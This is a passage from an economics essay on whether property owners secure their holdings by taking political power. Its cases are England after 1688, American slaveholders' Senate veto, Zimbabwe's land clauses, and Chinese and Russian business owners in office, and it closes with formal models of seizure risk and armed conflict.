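Cox replies that lenders who distrust a king mainly limit how much they lend and for how long, because a high interest rate only gives him more reason to default. Nobody willingly made the English Crown a long-term loan before 1693, but by 1715 its long-term debt was £29.6 million. William's wars would have increased his need to borrow under any constitution, but that need alone doesn't explain why people were willing to lend. The amount of lending therefore supports North and Weingast better than the interest rates do.

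An episode from before the Revolution supports the same conclusion. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than a million pounds of debt. According to Cox, he defaulted on loans he had taken on his own authority, but not on those Parliament had approved.

All of this concerns people who lent to the state. Gregory Clark, an economic historian, looked instead at the returns that private owners earned on their capital and found no clear change around 1688. Cox partly agrees with the critics. He thinks the Stuarts were untrustworthy mainly about Parliament's constitutional rights and less about their subjects' private property. If he is right, h was already low for most landowners, and the Revolution can't show whether political power would have protected a farm or workshop that was at greater risk.

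Protection also depends on who holds the power. Most members of Parliament were landowners, and a default on the government's debts would have let them cut their own taxes. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, uses interest rates to argue that the government's promises became more or less credible depending on which party controlled the two houses and the ministries. The government's creditors had few seats, but they belonged to the Whig coalition, which voted together on religion, foreign policy and finance. Stasavage also describes a 1715 proposal for limited government in France that was meant to make it easier to repudiate the debt.

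In Guimaraes and Sheedy's model, a seizure harms the rulers because some of them would lose their places. But a parliament of landowners could have voted to stop paying creditors without any member losing his seat. The creditors were safer when their allies held a veto, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors don't need power themselves. It also suggests that an owner should care about who shares power as well as how many do.

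A veto cannot protect creditors from every loss. They could use it to block a law that cancelled the debt, but not to make anyone raise the money to pay it. If the taxes that Parliament had set aside for a loan brought in too little, the government would default unless Crown and Parliament agreed on new taxes.

Property owners also paid much higher taxes in exchange for protection from arbitrary seizure. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and had tripled by 1700. The owners' own representatives had approved these taxes. In Acemoglu's terms, this may still have been a good bargain, because owners can plan around a tax they have agreed to.

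### Slaveholders and the United States Senate

In the United States, slaveholders used political power to protect their "property" in human beings, who numbered nearly four million in 1860. Calling abolition expropriation describes it only from the owners' point of view. Enslaved people had already lost their liberty, their labour and often their children to force, without compensation.

The Constitution of 1787 contained several promises to slaveholders. It prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and it required free states to return people who escaped. But the free states' population grew faster, which gave them an increasing majority in the House of Representatives, and Southern owners had to consider what that majority might do later.

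In his 1998 essay *Political Stability and Civil War*, Weingast argues that the Senate gave slaveholders the guarantee they wanted. Every state has two senators, whatever its population, so southern senators could block any law that threatened slavery as long as at least half of the states allowed it. Congress often admitted new states in pairs to keep the balance, such as Maine (free, 1820) and Missouri (slave, 1821), then Arkansas (slave, 1836) and Michigan (free, 1837). By 1848 there were fifteen slave states and fifteen free ones.

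Southern senators used this power. In 1819 the House voted to phase out slavery in Missouri, and in 1846 it voted to keep slavery out of any land the United States took from Mexico. Neither measure passed the Senate.

The balance between free and slave states ended in 1850, when California entered as a free state, and by 1859 there were eighteen free states and fifteen slave states. Abraham Lincoln said that he would not interfere with slavery in the states where it existed. On Weingast's reading, southern slave owners had little reason to rely on such a promise once they had lost their veto. Seven states seceded between Lincoln's election and his inauguration. Their new confederacy's constitution forbade any law against "the right of property in negro slaves".

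The balance may have mattered less than this account suggests. Northern Democrats often voted with the South, so slaveholders could win in the Senate with fewer than half the seats. They did so in 1854, when Congress opened Kansas and Nebraska to slavery. They also did not need the balance to stop an amendment abolishing slavery. Amendments require the approval of three-quarters of the states, so fifteen slave states could have blocked one in a Union of up to 59. The Senate veto was more useful against indirect threats, such as a ban on slavery in new territories, which would over time have produced more free states.

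The Civil War then removed both protections, and slaveholders lost the political power that had protected their claims. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and the Fourteenth, three years later, barred former owners from collecting compensation by voiding all claims for the loss of enslaved people.

The device had worked well for slaveholders for decades, and the people they enslaved suffered for it. The number of enslaved people rose from about 1.5 million in 1820 to nearly 4 million in 1860. They would have been better off if the promise to their owners had been less credible, though a political economist who looked only at how secure owners felt could count these years as a success for credible promises.

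### Zimbabwe's protections with an end date

White landowners in Zimbabwe received political protection for a limited time. Negotiations at Lancaster House in London ended the war over white rule in December 1979, and the new constitution took effect at independence on 18 April 1980. About 6,000 commercial farmers, nearly all of them white, then held around 40% of the country's land. Colonial governments had taken much of that land from Africans and reserved it for whites by law.

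The constitution set aside 20 of the 100 seats in the House of Assembly for a separate roll of white, Asian and mixed-race voters. For seven years, only a unanimous vote of the House could abolish these seats. The government could take under-used farmland for resettlement, but it had to pay prompt and adequate compensation, which owners could send abroad. For ten years, only a unanimous vote could change that clause.

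The seats alone would have given the farmers little protection, because most constitutional amendments needed 70 votes and the House had 80 other members. The white members had a veto because some amendments required a unanimous vote, and a single member could have used it.

Parliament abolished the reserved seats in 1987, as soon as the seven years were over. The land clause lost its special protection in April 1990. By the end of that year, Parliament had amended the constitution to let the government take any farmland, whether or not the owner was using it, and to bar the courts from ruling on whether the compensation was fair.

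Yet the mass seizures began only in 2000. That February, voters rejected a draft constitution that Robert Mugabe's government had supported, and a new opposition party looked strong enough to win the coming elections. Within weeks, war veterans and supporters of the ruling party began to occupy white-owned farms. In April Parliament changed the constitution again, so that the state owed compensation only for improvements such as buildings and left Britain to pay for the land. By 2005 most white farmers had lost their land, and a further amendment that year gave the state title to the farms it had taken and barred their owners from challenging this in court.

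The farmers lost their means of blocking a seizure when the clauses expired, but the government had no urgent reason to carry one out until ten years later, when it risked losing office. A farmer who looked at the government's record in 1995 would have seen only how it acted before it was in serious trouble.

The farmers might have lost their land even if they had kept their veto, because a government that lets its supporters occupy farms by force may also ignore a vote in parliament. The farmers' power was de jure, and by 2000 they had little de facto power to back it up.

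Protecting the farmers' property harmed other people here as well. In the 1980s the government had to pay for land that earlier governments had taken from Africans by force, and it resettled only about 50,000 of a planned 162,000 families. Ending the protection also led to new injustices. After 2000 many black farm workers lost their jobs and homes, and allies of the ruling party received some of the best farms.

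### Why owners try to make their power permanent

A share in political power protects an owner's property only while he keeps that share, and he can see this in advance. Suppose his property is completely safe while he has a veto and faces a 20% risk of seizure every year afterwards. If the property yields 1 a year and the discount factor β is 0.95, it is worth about 4.2 to him with no veto, 10.5 with a veto that lasts ten years, 14.3 with one that lasts twenty, and 20 with one that lasts forever. Extending the veto from ten years to twenty is therefore worth almost four years' income to him at the start, so he has reason to spend a good deal on extending it even when nobody is threatening him.

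Entrenching power means making it hard for others to take away. Zimbabwe's negotiators did this with a unanimity rule, but they agreed on a date when it would end. Southern politicians faced no such date, but to keep their veto they had to keep adding slave states as free ones joined. They backed the annexation of Texas, and some wanted the United States to acquire Cuba. Many also hoped to profit from new land, so we can't tell from their campaigns for expansion which motive was stronger. But an owner whose veto depends on a share of the seats may have to expand to keep it, and others can see this defence as aggression.

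England's arrangement lasted longer, perhaps because the king also gained from it. North and Weingast point out that William III received enough tax revenue for a major war against France, and kings who can raise money by agreement have less reason to seize it. Most Zimbabwean voters had no comparable reason to keep the land clause after 1990. This comparison rests on very few cases, but it suggests that owners are safer when the people they restrain also benefit from the restraint.

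Entrenchment can also weaken the protection that shared power gives to everyone else. Guimaraes and Sheedy imagine a constitution whose first page sets out who holds power and whose second page limits the seizure of property. The second page would be worthless if nobody could ever change the first. In their model, the people in power respect investors' property because they might lose their own places if the rules changed. If their places were secure forever, they could agree to take the investors' capital and lose nothing. An owner inside the group might still want entrenchment because it would protect his own place, but an investor outside the group would have no reason to trust its members.

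## Business owners in office: protection or profit?

About a third of the world's members of parliament come from the private sector, according to Szakonyi's *Politics for Profit*. Researchers can ask living business owners, unlike Stuart merchants or Southern planters, why they ran for office and what they pay to officials. They can also compare companies whose directors won seats with those whose directors lost. Much of this work comes from China and Russia, where local officials often have the means to take from private companies and the law does little to stop them.

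### What would tell the motives apart

Where property is safe, business owners have no need to seek office for protection, though they may still seek it for profit. Owners who seek protection should also pay fewer bribes once in office, but they have no particular need for more state contracts than before.

If only the risk of seizure differed between places, where owners seek office would show whether they want protection or profit. Suppose a seat brings contracts that add 0.1 a year to an owner's income. With a discount factor β of 0.95, these contracts are worth 2 to an owner who can't lose them, but only about 1 to an owner who faces a 5% risk of seizure every year. A higher risk would therefore make office less attractive to owners who want profit and more attractive to owners who want protection.

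In the model from *Businessman Candidates*, by Gehlbach, Sonin and Zhuravskaya, business owners run for office only where institutions do little to punish politicians who break their campaign promises. Owners run there because the winner can ignore voters and use the office to enrich himself. The same weak institutions are likely to make property unsafe, so we would expect more owners in office where institutions are weak, whether they seek protection or profit. But if influence over policy is worth too much to business, professional politicians enter the race for the money they can extract, and owners stay out. The number of owners in a parliament is therefore a poor measure of either motive.

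| What researchers might find | Does the protective motive predict it? | Does the profit motive predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| More owners seek office where institutions are weak | Yes | Yes, if weak institutions also make office more lucrative |
| Owners in office pay fewer bribes | Yes | Possibly, as a favour from officials |
| Owners in office sell more and win more contracts | Not directly | Yes |
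| Owners still seek office where property is safe | No | Yes |

*Renting Elected Office* (Szakonyi 2016), citing work by Braggion and Moore, reports that nearly half the members of Britain's Parliament in the late nineteenth century were company directors, and that they used their connections to help companies in new industries. Few places at the time protected a company's property better, so many of these directors probably wanted something other than protection. Owners in countries where property is less secure may still seek office for protection, but testing that requires evidence from those countries.

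### Do owners seek office where institutions are weak?

Li, Meng and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Entrepreneurs Enter Politics?*, matched data on private companies in China with indices of how well markets and their supporting institutions worked. When an index was one standard deviation better, an entrepreneur's probability of entering politics was 8 to 20% below its mean. If the mean were 20 in every 100 entrepreneurs, for example, the number would be about 16 to 18.

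The protective motive predicts this result, but the effect is moderate, and the indices cover more than the safety of property. Li and colleagues describe owners as responding to "state/market failure". Where banks won't lend to private companies, an owner might seek office to get a loan, which is closer to the profit motive.

Causation may also run from politics to business. *Plunging into the Sea* (2018) used six waves of a national survey of private companies, from 1997 to 2008, to study what happened after the Chinese Communist Party dropped its formal discrimination against entrepreneurs in 2002. The Party admitted very few existing entrepreneurs, but large numbers of Party members, especially senior officials, left for the private sector. These moves were more common in regions where the institutions that support markets were weaker. The study covers Party members, not legislators,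 so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding. But it means a region with weak institutions can have many politically connected owners even if no owner there sought office for protection.

As China's institutions improved, business owners should have had less reason to seek office for either protection or profit. Gamble (2021), in *The Chinese Entrepreneur*, describes this as the puzzle behind research by Xu-Hong Li and Xiaoya Liang of Fudan University, who look to Confucian ideas about public life for another reason. An owner who has already succeeded may want standing or feel a duty to serve. If so, evidence against the profit motive is not necessarily evidence that owners seek protection.

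### How a seat without power might protect its holder

The People's Congresses, China's legislatures from the county up to the national level, have considerable formal powers but very little influence over law or policy in practice. Yet many entrepreneurs want to join them. Yue Hou, a political scientist, argues that they mainly want to protect their property.

In her account, a seat in the local congress protects business owners because it suggests that they have powerful friends. A local official who wants money from a company can send inspectors from several bureaus, invent a fee or ask for a bribe. He risks trouble if the owner knows someone higher up who will punish him, but he usually can't tell which owners do, so he avoids those with seats and looks for easier targets. Owners don't have to vote or complain to get this protection.

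Hou's dissertation, *Participatory autocracy* (2015), draws on 106 interviews she conducted with entrepreneurs, officials and local scholars in five provinces over 16 months. Her interviewees described expropriation as widespread, and she found that owners with seats in local legislatures were less likely to suffer it severely. She also analyzed a nationally representative survey of private entrepreneurs, in which those with seats spent 25% less on informal payments to officials than those without.

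The survey can't show that the seats caused the difference. Owners who win seats may have had powerful friends before they ran, and those friends might have kept officials away anyway. The comparison could also understate how much a seat helps, if the owners whom officials harass most try hardest to get one.

Hou's experiments address this problem by assigning the connection at random. She sent officials across the country the kind of practical question an entrepreneur might ask, and a random subset of the messages mentioned a connection to the local legislature. According to her dissertation, officials were 35% more likely to respond to these messages. If they answered 40 of every 100 ordinary messages, they would answer 54 of every 100 that mentioned a connection. *Legislator Status and Political Capital* (Hou 2019) reports two national experiments of this kind and also finds that Communist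 Party membership brought no better treatment.

The contrast with Party membership fits her account well. Tens of millions of people belong to the Party, so an official can learn almost nothing from membership about who an owner's friends are. The contrast also makes it less likely that officials were simply rewarding loyalty to the regime.

The experiments, however, measured only whether officials answered a question. An official who replies promptly to a legislator's friend may be afraid to ask him for a bribe, or may hope to do him a favour. A responsive official is also useful to someone who wants a permit or a plot of land, not just to someone who wants protection. So the experiments are good evidence that a seat in the legislature changes how officials behave, but they don't show whether its holder uses it to protect property.

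### What owners say they want

The interviews in *Motivations to Run* support the protective motive, but figures that Hou presented in a talk at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Study of Contemporary China (CSCC) support it less clearly. According to CSCC's report of the talk, 87% of the entrepreneurs who had become legislators said they wanted political connections, 77% cited political development, and 56% said they wanted to protect their property. The percentages total well over 100, so many people gave more than one reason.

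Hou had expected protection to come first of the three, but it came last. She suggested that some entrepreneurs were afraid to mention it, because saying they need protection from the state amounts to accusing the state of theft. That is plausible, but owners who have profited from office have a reason to overstate their need for protection, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The most common answer, "connections", is also the least informative, because an owner can use a connection either to stop an inspection or to win a contract. In the Asia Experts Forum interview *Dr. Yue Hou on Private Property Rights in China*, Hou describes entrepreneurs both as defending themselves through the People's Congress and as depending on the government for permits, land and contracts. A more useful survey question would ask owners what they would do with a seat if officials stopped demanding bribes.

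### Is protection worth the price of a seat?

Hou opened her talk by asking whether anyone would pay $300,000 for a seat in a legislature with no effect on policy or law. A scandal in Hengyang, a city in Hunan province, suggests that this price is realistic. The authorities sacked 56 provincial legislators whom they accused of bribing 518 local lawmakers for their votes. A report carried by China Digital Times put the payments at more than 110 million yuan, which is about 2 million yuan (roughly US$320,000) for each of the 56. Officials in Hengyang also paid bribes for advancement, so some buyers may not have been business owners.

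According to CSCC, the companies of entrepreneurs with seats paid 2.28% of their revenue in exactions, and a seat cut these payments by 24.1%. Without seats, they would have paid about 3%, so a seat saves them roughly 0.7% of revenue a year. At a price of $300,000, a seat costs $60,000 a year over a five-year term. A company would need yearly sales of more than $8 million for the savings alone to cover that. Many Chinese companies are much larger, so protection could explain why their owners pay for seats, but it doesn't explain why the owner of a small company would.

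An owner might be buying protection against seizure as well as smaller payments. Hou (2019), in *Protection from Predation*, compares the cost of a seat to an insurance premium. People pay for insurance every year to guard against a rare disaster, and they don't consider the money wasted if it never comes. For a company worth $10 million, $60,000 a year is a fair price if the seat lowers h, the yearly chance of seizure, by 0.6 percentage points.

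Such a small change would be very hard to detect. Suppose h is 1.6% for owners without seats and 1% for owners with them. In a survey of 1,000 of each, about 16 of the first group and 10 of the second would lose their companies in a given year, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The protective explanation is therefore hard to test. Protection against the loss they fear most may be a good reason for owners to buy a seat, even though no ordinary survey could confirm that a seat provides it. Researchers can measure the small, frequent exactions, but avoiding these is worth less to most owners than the profits a seat may bring.

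### What a seat in the National People's Congress earns

Truex (2014), in *The returns to office in a rubber stamp parliament*, estimated those profits for the national legislature, where more than 500 of the roughly 3,000 deputies ran companies. He compared companies that had a seat in the 11th Congress, from 2008 to 2012, with companies that didn't. He used entropy balancing to weight the companies without a seat so that, on average, their financial characteristics before the Congress began matched those of the companies with one. He then tracked how both groups' results changed.

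A national seat added about 1.5 percentage points to a company's returns and 3 to 4 percentage points to its operating profit margin in a given year. A company with sales of 1 billion yuan would make an extra 30 to 40 million yuan. As a share of revenue, that is four to six times what Hou's local legislators saved on informal payments. The comparison is rough, because a national seat carries more prestige than a county one and the companies differ. Still, if a national seat adds this much profit, a rational owner would want one even without any threat to his property.

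Truex could match companies only on characteristics that appear in their accounts. If the Party gives seats to owners it already plans to favour, their companies would have done better even without the seats. He attributes most of the gain to reputation rather than formal influence over policy. This resembles the signal Hou describes, but for a different audience. An owner can't separate the two effects, because the same seat that deters a tax inspector may also persuade a bank or a customer that the company is a safe partner.

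### Narrow winners and narrow losers in Russia

Close elections allow a better comparison, because a director who wins a seat by a few votes probably runs much the same sort of company as one who loses by a few votes. Any later difference between their companies is therefore likely to come from the seat. Szakonyi (2018), in *Businesspeople in Elected Office*, applied this method, known as regression discontinuity, to 2,703 Russian companies with directors who ran for regional legislatures between 2004 and 2013. Winning raised a company's revenue by 60% and its profitability by 15% over a term.

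He also tested two explanations for the gains. Banks and investors might trust a company more when its director holds office, or the director might get better access to the bureaucrats who make decisions about it. The evidence supported access to bureaucrats.

The effects are large, but few companies had a director in an election close enough to provide the best evidence. The appendix to Szakonyi's *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (2017) shows that only 88 companies had a director running in an election decided by less than 2% of the vote, and 222 in one decided by less than 5%. Szakonyi found no clear sign that winners and losers differed beforehand, but with so few companies only big differences would be detectable. In the group of 88, winners' companies had about half the revenue of losers' companies before the election. In the group of 222, they had about a third, after adjustment for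 the margin of victory, and that gap is on the edge of statistical significance. Small companies often grow faster than large ones, so the winners' companies might have grown faster anyway. Szakonyi adjusts for each company's earlier revenue, which should remove most of this problem but perhaps not all.

The revenue result is more robust than the profit margin result. Winners have higher average revenue over the whole term in nearly every version of the test, including one that uses almost the whole dataset. The estimates range from about a third more revenue to more than double, so the 60% figure is only approximate. The gain in profit margins is clear among companies in close elections but absent in the full dataset.

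Higher revenue doesn't prove that business owners used office for profit, because protection can raise revenue too. A company that no longer loses weeks to inspections can finish more orders, and a director with access to bureaucrats might use it to stop the inspections. Szakonyi's findings on competitors are evidence against this explanation. Winning a seat roughly doubled a company's revenue where fewer than four competitors from the same industry also had people in the legislature, but brought no measurable gain where four or more did. Officials could leave ten legislators alone as easily as one, but if legislators divide up contracts and land, each gets less as their number grows. In *Guarding the Guardians*, by contrast, property becomes safer as more people share power.

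The simpler explanation is that these directors were competing for favours. Protection could still be a motive, since competitors who hold seats might use them to attack the company. The groups are also small, with only 140 companies facing four or more competitors.

The gains were also larger in regions with more political competition. Officials there are presumably less free to seize property, so protection should be worth less. But political competition isn't a direct measure of h, and a Russian region could have both contested elections and predatory officials.

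### Why Russian owners run instead of lobbying

Owners may seek a seat for reasons other than the benefits it turns out to bring. A director might run because he is afraid of losing his company and discover the contracts only after he has won. Szakonyi's dissertation, *Renting Elected Office*, therefore also examines which owners run. It covers 8,829 companies with links to candidates for regional legislatures between 2004 and 2011.

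Running for office takes a lot of time and money, and most companies that want something from a legislature can pay a politician to get it. But the politician may take the money and do nothing, or help a competitor who offers more. Courts won't enforce such a bargain, but a strong political party can, because it can punish members who don't deliver. Szakonyi predicts that owners will run when parties are too weak to do this and when competitors have their own people in the legislature. He found that both weak parties and competition among a few large companies made owners more likely to run. Company size and voters' incomes affected whether owners could afford a campaign.

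In this argument, as in the one about seizure, someone with power can't make a credible promise, so the owner takes the power himself. But here the promise is to provide a favour, not to leave the owner's property alone. So proof that owners seek office because they can't trust politicians would not show that they fear expropriation.

Szakonyi's main example is Aleksandr Shpeter, who ran one of the largest construction companies in the Siberian region of Tomsk. In 2006 the city switched to open auctions for building land, and companies from Moscow and Turkey were preparing to enter the market. Shpeter said competitors come to collect money, not to bring it. He won a seat in the regional legislature in 2007. The financial crisis then cut local construction by as much as 40% in a year, but his company survived and held 42% of the market by 2013. From 2009 he was publicly suspected of using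 his position to get state contracts, loans and government guarantees. A regional deputy told Szakonyi that new contracts went to companies on a "white list" of preferred developers.

Shpeter was defending his market share against other builders. Losing customers to a cheaper competitor is not a seizure of property, so the motive for using office to prevent it is profit. An owner may not feel the difference and might sincerely tell an interviewer that he ran to protect his business, which is another reason to be cautious about what owners say. One company's success also doesn't show how much the seat helped, since a large local builder might have survived the crisis without it.

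### Telling protection from a favour

People at Hou's talk questioned the line she drew between rents and protection. Whether an owner gains protection when an official stops demanding money depends on what the owner owed to begin with. Suppose two companies each make 100,000 yuan less in informal payments after their directors win seats. An inspector had been inventing safety violations at the first company and charging to overlook them. The second company had real violations, which the inspector now ignores for free. Only the first company has gained protection, since the second is now free to break the law. Yet both owners could truthfully report in a survey that their payments had fallen.

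The fall in exactions may also overstate what owners gain from holding a seat. An owner who bribed local lawmakers to get his seat has paid an exaction in advance. If an official needs a certain sum each year, he may take more from owners without seats to make up for what he no longer dares to demand from those with seats. The gap between the two groups then grows partly because owners without seats are paying more.

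None of these studies has all the evidence needed to tell whether owners seek office mainly for protection or for profit. Hou measures exactions but cannot compare narrow winners with narrow losers, while Szakonyi's study of close elections measures sales and profits but not demands for bribes. A stronger test would track illegal demands, sales and profits in the same companies, in regions where such demands are common and regions where they are rare. If the protective motive dominates, a seat should mainly reduce illegal demands and lose most of its appeal where they are rare. If the profit motive dominates, contracts should keep a seat attractive in both kinds of region.

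So far, the case that business owners seek office for protection is stronger in China than in Russia. Chinese owners with seats pay less to officials, and many say they wanted protection even though it may be risky to say so. But Truex's estimates show that seats in China can also bring large profits, so owners in congresses may not all be seeking protection. The Russian evidence is stronger on cause and effect, and most of it points to profit.

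### Protection that works because others lack it

Hou calls the result in China "selective property rights," which CSCC's *Political Science Professor Yue Hou's New Book on Property Rights in China* describes as individualized and predictable. An owner who holds a seat can plan ahead because officials leave him alone, but his seat does not protect other businesses. English lenders gained broader protection after 1688, because Parliament refused to let the Crown default and so protected everyone who held the same debt.

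Owners in office have little reason to press for protection that covers other businesses too. If it were granted, someone who had paid $300,000 for relief from exactions would see his competitors get the same relief for nothing. Hou examined a small sample of proposals that entrepreneurs had submitted as legislators, and found that they seldom raised property rights. That could mean they preferred to keep the advantage to themselves. Or they may have thought such proposals were pointless in a legislature with so little power, or dangerous to sign.

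Even generous officeholders could not extend this kind of protection to many owners. Hou points out that seats are hard to get and that the strategy can't work for everyone. In her account, officials leave legislators alone because a seat signals powerful friends, and it does so only because most owners don't have one. If every owner in a county sat in its congress, officials could no longer use seats to identify those with powerful friends, and they could go back to guessing whom to target.

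## When the risk of seizure favours power over more wealth

A business owner with $300,000 to spare could spend it on a seat in a local congress or on a new production line. Arithmetic can show when fear of seizure is reason enough to buy the seat, and when the production line is still the better choice despite that fear.

### The same money spent two ways

As before, property that yields 1 a year is worth

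V = 1/(1 − β(1 − h))

to an owner with patience β who faces a yearly risk of seizure h. Suppose h is 5% and the owner can afford one of two things. He can expand his holdings by 50%, or he can buy political power that cuts the risk to 1%. The example is an invented illustration, not a published result.

| | Value to a patient owner (β = 0.99) | Value to an impatient owner (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
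| Does neither | 16.8 | 4.17 |
| Expands by 50% | 25.2 | 6.25 |
| Buys power | 50.3 | 4.81 |
| Does both | 75.4 | 7.21 |

Buying power triples the value of the patient owner's property, so he should choose it over expansion. The impatient owner should expand, because power would add only about 15% to the value of his property. An owner can expect to keep his property for about twenty years if the annual risk of seizure is 5%, and for about a hundred if it is 1%. But the impatient owner gives income twenty years away only about 1% of the weight he gives to this year's, so the extra eighty years are worth almost nothing to him.

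The denominator of the formula equals (1 − β) + βh. The first term is the owner's loss from his impatience, and the second is his loss from the risk of seizure. For the impatient owner, the terms are 0.20 and 0.04, so complete safety would remove only a sixth of the total. For the patient owner, they are 0.01 and about 0.05, so the risk of seizure accounts for most of the total.

Power that removed the risk of seizure entirely would multiply V by 1 + βh/(1 − β). For the patient owner, this is worth more than a 50% expansion whenever h is above about 0.5%. The threshold rises to about 2.6% when β is 0.95 and 12.5% when β is 0.8. When h is zero, there is no risk to remove, so expansion is worth more at any level of patience.

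Few people are as patient as a β of 0.99 implies, since it means accepting a return of about 1% a year. In the original example, power and expansion are equally good when β is about 0.935, which corresponds to a return of about 7%. An owner who expects to earn more than that on his money does better to expand. So even a 5% yearly risk of losing everything may not justify buying power for an ordinary business, though a family that plans for its grandchildren could reasonably choose power.

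Power also has to last about fifteen years to be the better choice for the patient owner. With five-year terms, he would need to win his seat three times in a row. If the risk returns to 5% after ten years, buying power gives him a value of only 22.9, less than he would get from expanding.

### More danger, less reason to seek power

Where seizure is common, power is worth much to an owner only if it greatly reduces the risk. At a risk of 50%, property is worth only about two years' income even to the patient owner. Cutting the risk by four points, to 46%, adds about 9% to its value, whereas the same four points tripled the value when the risk was 5%. The gain is small because he will probably still lose the property within a couple of years. Cutting the risk from 50% to 10% would add more than 350%. A seat on the town council may do little for an owner in a country where only a place in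 the president's inner circle keeps property safe.

A large cut in risk can also be worth less than a small one, because an owner who faces a high risk has little expected income left to protect. For the patient owner, cutting the risk from 50% to 10% adds 7.2 years' income, while cutting it from 5% to 1% adds 33.4. If power costs ten years' income, an owner who faces a 5% risk should buy it and an owner who faces a 50% risk should not, even though it would cut his risk by forty percentage points. If power always removes four-fifths of the risk, the gain is largest when the initial risk, h, is about 2.3%, and shrinks as h moves above or below that level.

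High risk also gives owners a reason to spend what they have. At a 50% risk, the patient owner values next year's income at about half of this year's, while the impatient owner at a 5% risk values it at about three-quarters. A patient person in a very dangerous place therefore behaves like an impatient person in a safer one, and may invest in neither power nor a bigger business.

This makes it harder to test for a protective motive by watching how owners' interest in office changes with h. The motive disappears when the risk is zero, but it doesn't grow steadily as the risk rises. A study that compared regions might therefore find no link between the risk of seizure and the number of owners in office, even if all of them had run for protection. The moderate link between weak institutions and entrepreneurs' entry into Chinese politics is hard to interpret for the same reason.

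A patient owner gains the most from removing the last few percentage points of seizure risk. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% raises the value of his property by about half, while cutting it from 50% to 49% raises it by only 2%. An owner who is already fairly safe may therefore still pay a great deal to become safer. This could be one reason why people who already have power keep seeking more, though it applies only to the very patient. With β at 0.8, the cut from 2% to 1% adds less than 4% to the property's value.

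### When both sides arm

In the formula, the owner's risk falls when he buys power, but in practice the people he fears can respond by arming themselves too. Economists study this with models in which each side divides its resources between "guns" and "butter", where guns can stand for anything that helps one side take or keep goods at the other's expense. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) reviews this work, which owes much to Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. Economists use similar mathematics for lobbying.

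In the basic model, two sides start with equal resources. Each turns some of them into guns and the rest into butter, and then they fight over all the butter. If they have G₁ and G₂ guns, the first side wins with probability G₁^m/(G₁^m + G₂^m), where m measures how effective guns are. Each side keeps adding guns until the gain in its chance of winning is worth no more than the butter it gives up. Each side therefore spends m/(m + 1) of its resources on guns.

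If m is 1 and each side starts with 100, each spends 50 on guns and expects to end up with 50. If m is 0.5, each spends a third. Both would expect 100 if they could credibly promise not to arm, but neither can. The guns don't make either side safer, because they cancel out and each side still has a 50% chance of losing everything. An owner who stayed unarmed would do even worse, since his rival could take all the butter with a few guns. An owner may therefore need power just to avoid falling behind, even when it leaves h no lower than if nobody had armed.

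Now suppose one side starts with 140 and the other with 60, and m is still 1. Both spend 50 on guns, which leaves the richer side 90 to produce with and the poorer side 10. Each has a 50% chance of winning the 100 units of butter, so both expect 50. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side gains relatively more from fighting than from producing, so it puts a larger share of what it has into guns.

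In this model, more wealth is a poor substitute for power. If the richer side's resources grow by 10, each side buys 2.5 more guns and total butter rises by 5. The richer side can expect to get only 2.5 of that butter, a quarter of what it added. But this result depends on the model's simple assumption that every unit of resources produces the same amount of butter. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the two sides don't necessarily end up equal under more general assumptions.

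Being good at producing can even be a disadvantage, because a productive side gives up more butter for every gun. Suppose two sides have 100 units of resources each, and the first can make four times as much butter from the same resources. With m at 1, the model's equations give the first side half as many guns as its rival. It produces 93% of the butter but has only a one in three chance of keeping it. In an earlier model, from 1992, Skaperdas also allowed each side's work to become more valuable when the other side works too.

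Two sides can often avoid a fight by dividing the goods, but each must still arm to get a good share. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that patient sides may fight anyway, because winning can end the contest for good. In an invented example, two sides contest 100 units every year. If they settle, each gets 50 a year but spends 25 on arms. If they fight, they destroy this year's 100, the loser never recovers, and the winner gets everything from then on without needing to arm. Once they have paid for this year's arms, patient sides with a discount factor β of 0.9 would each value settling at 275 and fighting at 450. Less patient sides, with β at 0.5, would value settling at 75 and fighting at only 50.

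So patience makes an owner value protection, but it can also make him more dangerous to the people around him. In Acemoglu's model, patience leads a ruler to leave property alone, because he expects to tax it for years. Fighting is attractive here because a single win can end the need to bargain for good, but the ruler in Acemoglu's model has no way to win such a victory over the citizens.

### Shields, swords and the cost of safety

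The guns in the basic model are used for both attack and defence. In *Swords or Plowshares*, Grossman and Kim (1995) separate offensive weapons from fortifications. They focus on an outcome in which nobody buys offensive weapons and everyone's property is completely secure. If owners could buy only fortifications, they could protect themselves without threatening anyone, but political power usually does pose some threat to others.

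Protecting property also takes money away from growth. Grossman and Kim's *Predation and Accumulation* shows this with two families over many generations, one that owns productive capital and another that may try to take it. While the potential robbers are relatively poor, the owners tolerate some losses because full protection would cost more than they lose. With each generation, the owners' property becomes less secure, their capital grows more slowly and the robbers become relatively richer. Eventually a generation of owners finds its property so insecure that it builds enough fortifications to deter robbery altogether. That generation accumulates capital more slowly than the ones that tolerated robbery.

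That matches the choice between power and expansion in the first example, except that the family's best choice changes as its rivals grow richer. It also means that owners who save little may be afraid of losing their property or may be spending heavily to keep it safe, so slow growth isn't a sign of insecurity.

Great inequality can make deterrence less attractive. In *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, the privileged guard their property well enough to deter robbery if the poor are numerous and not too much worse off than the privileged. Otherwise, the privileged tolerate some robbery.

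### Wealth buys power and attracts seizure

A bigger business is a more tempting target, but the comparison between power and expansion assumed that it faces the same risk as a smaller one. *The Paradox of Civilization* (Dal Bó, Hernández and Mazzuca, 2015) describes the same problem for early societies, in which prosperity attracted predation. If expanding by 50% raised the patient owner's risk from 5% to 8%, his property would still be worth 16.8, so he would gain nothing from the expansion.

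Wealth can also reduce the risk of seizure. If expansion cut the risk from 5% to 2%, it would be worth as much to the patient owner as buying power, and he would have no reason to choose power over more wealth. So the claim that wealth is no substitute for power depends on how h changes as an owner grows richer, and a modest rise or fall is enough to reverse the answer.

Power and wealth make each other more valuable, even if the risk of seizure doesn't depend on wealth. Economists call such things complements. Power adds 33.4 to the value of the patient owner's property at its original size, and 50.2 after he has expanded by half. Expansion adds 8.4 when the risk is 5%, and 25.1 when it is 1%. An owner therefore has more reason to seek power after becoming richer, and more reason to expand after winning office.

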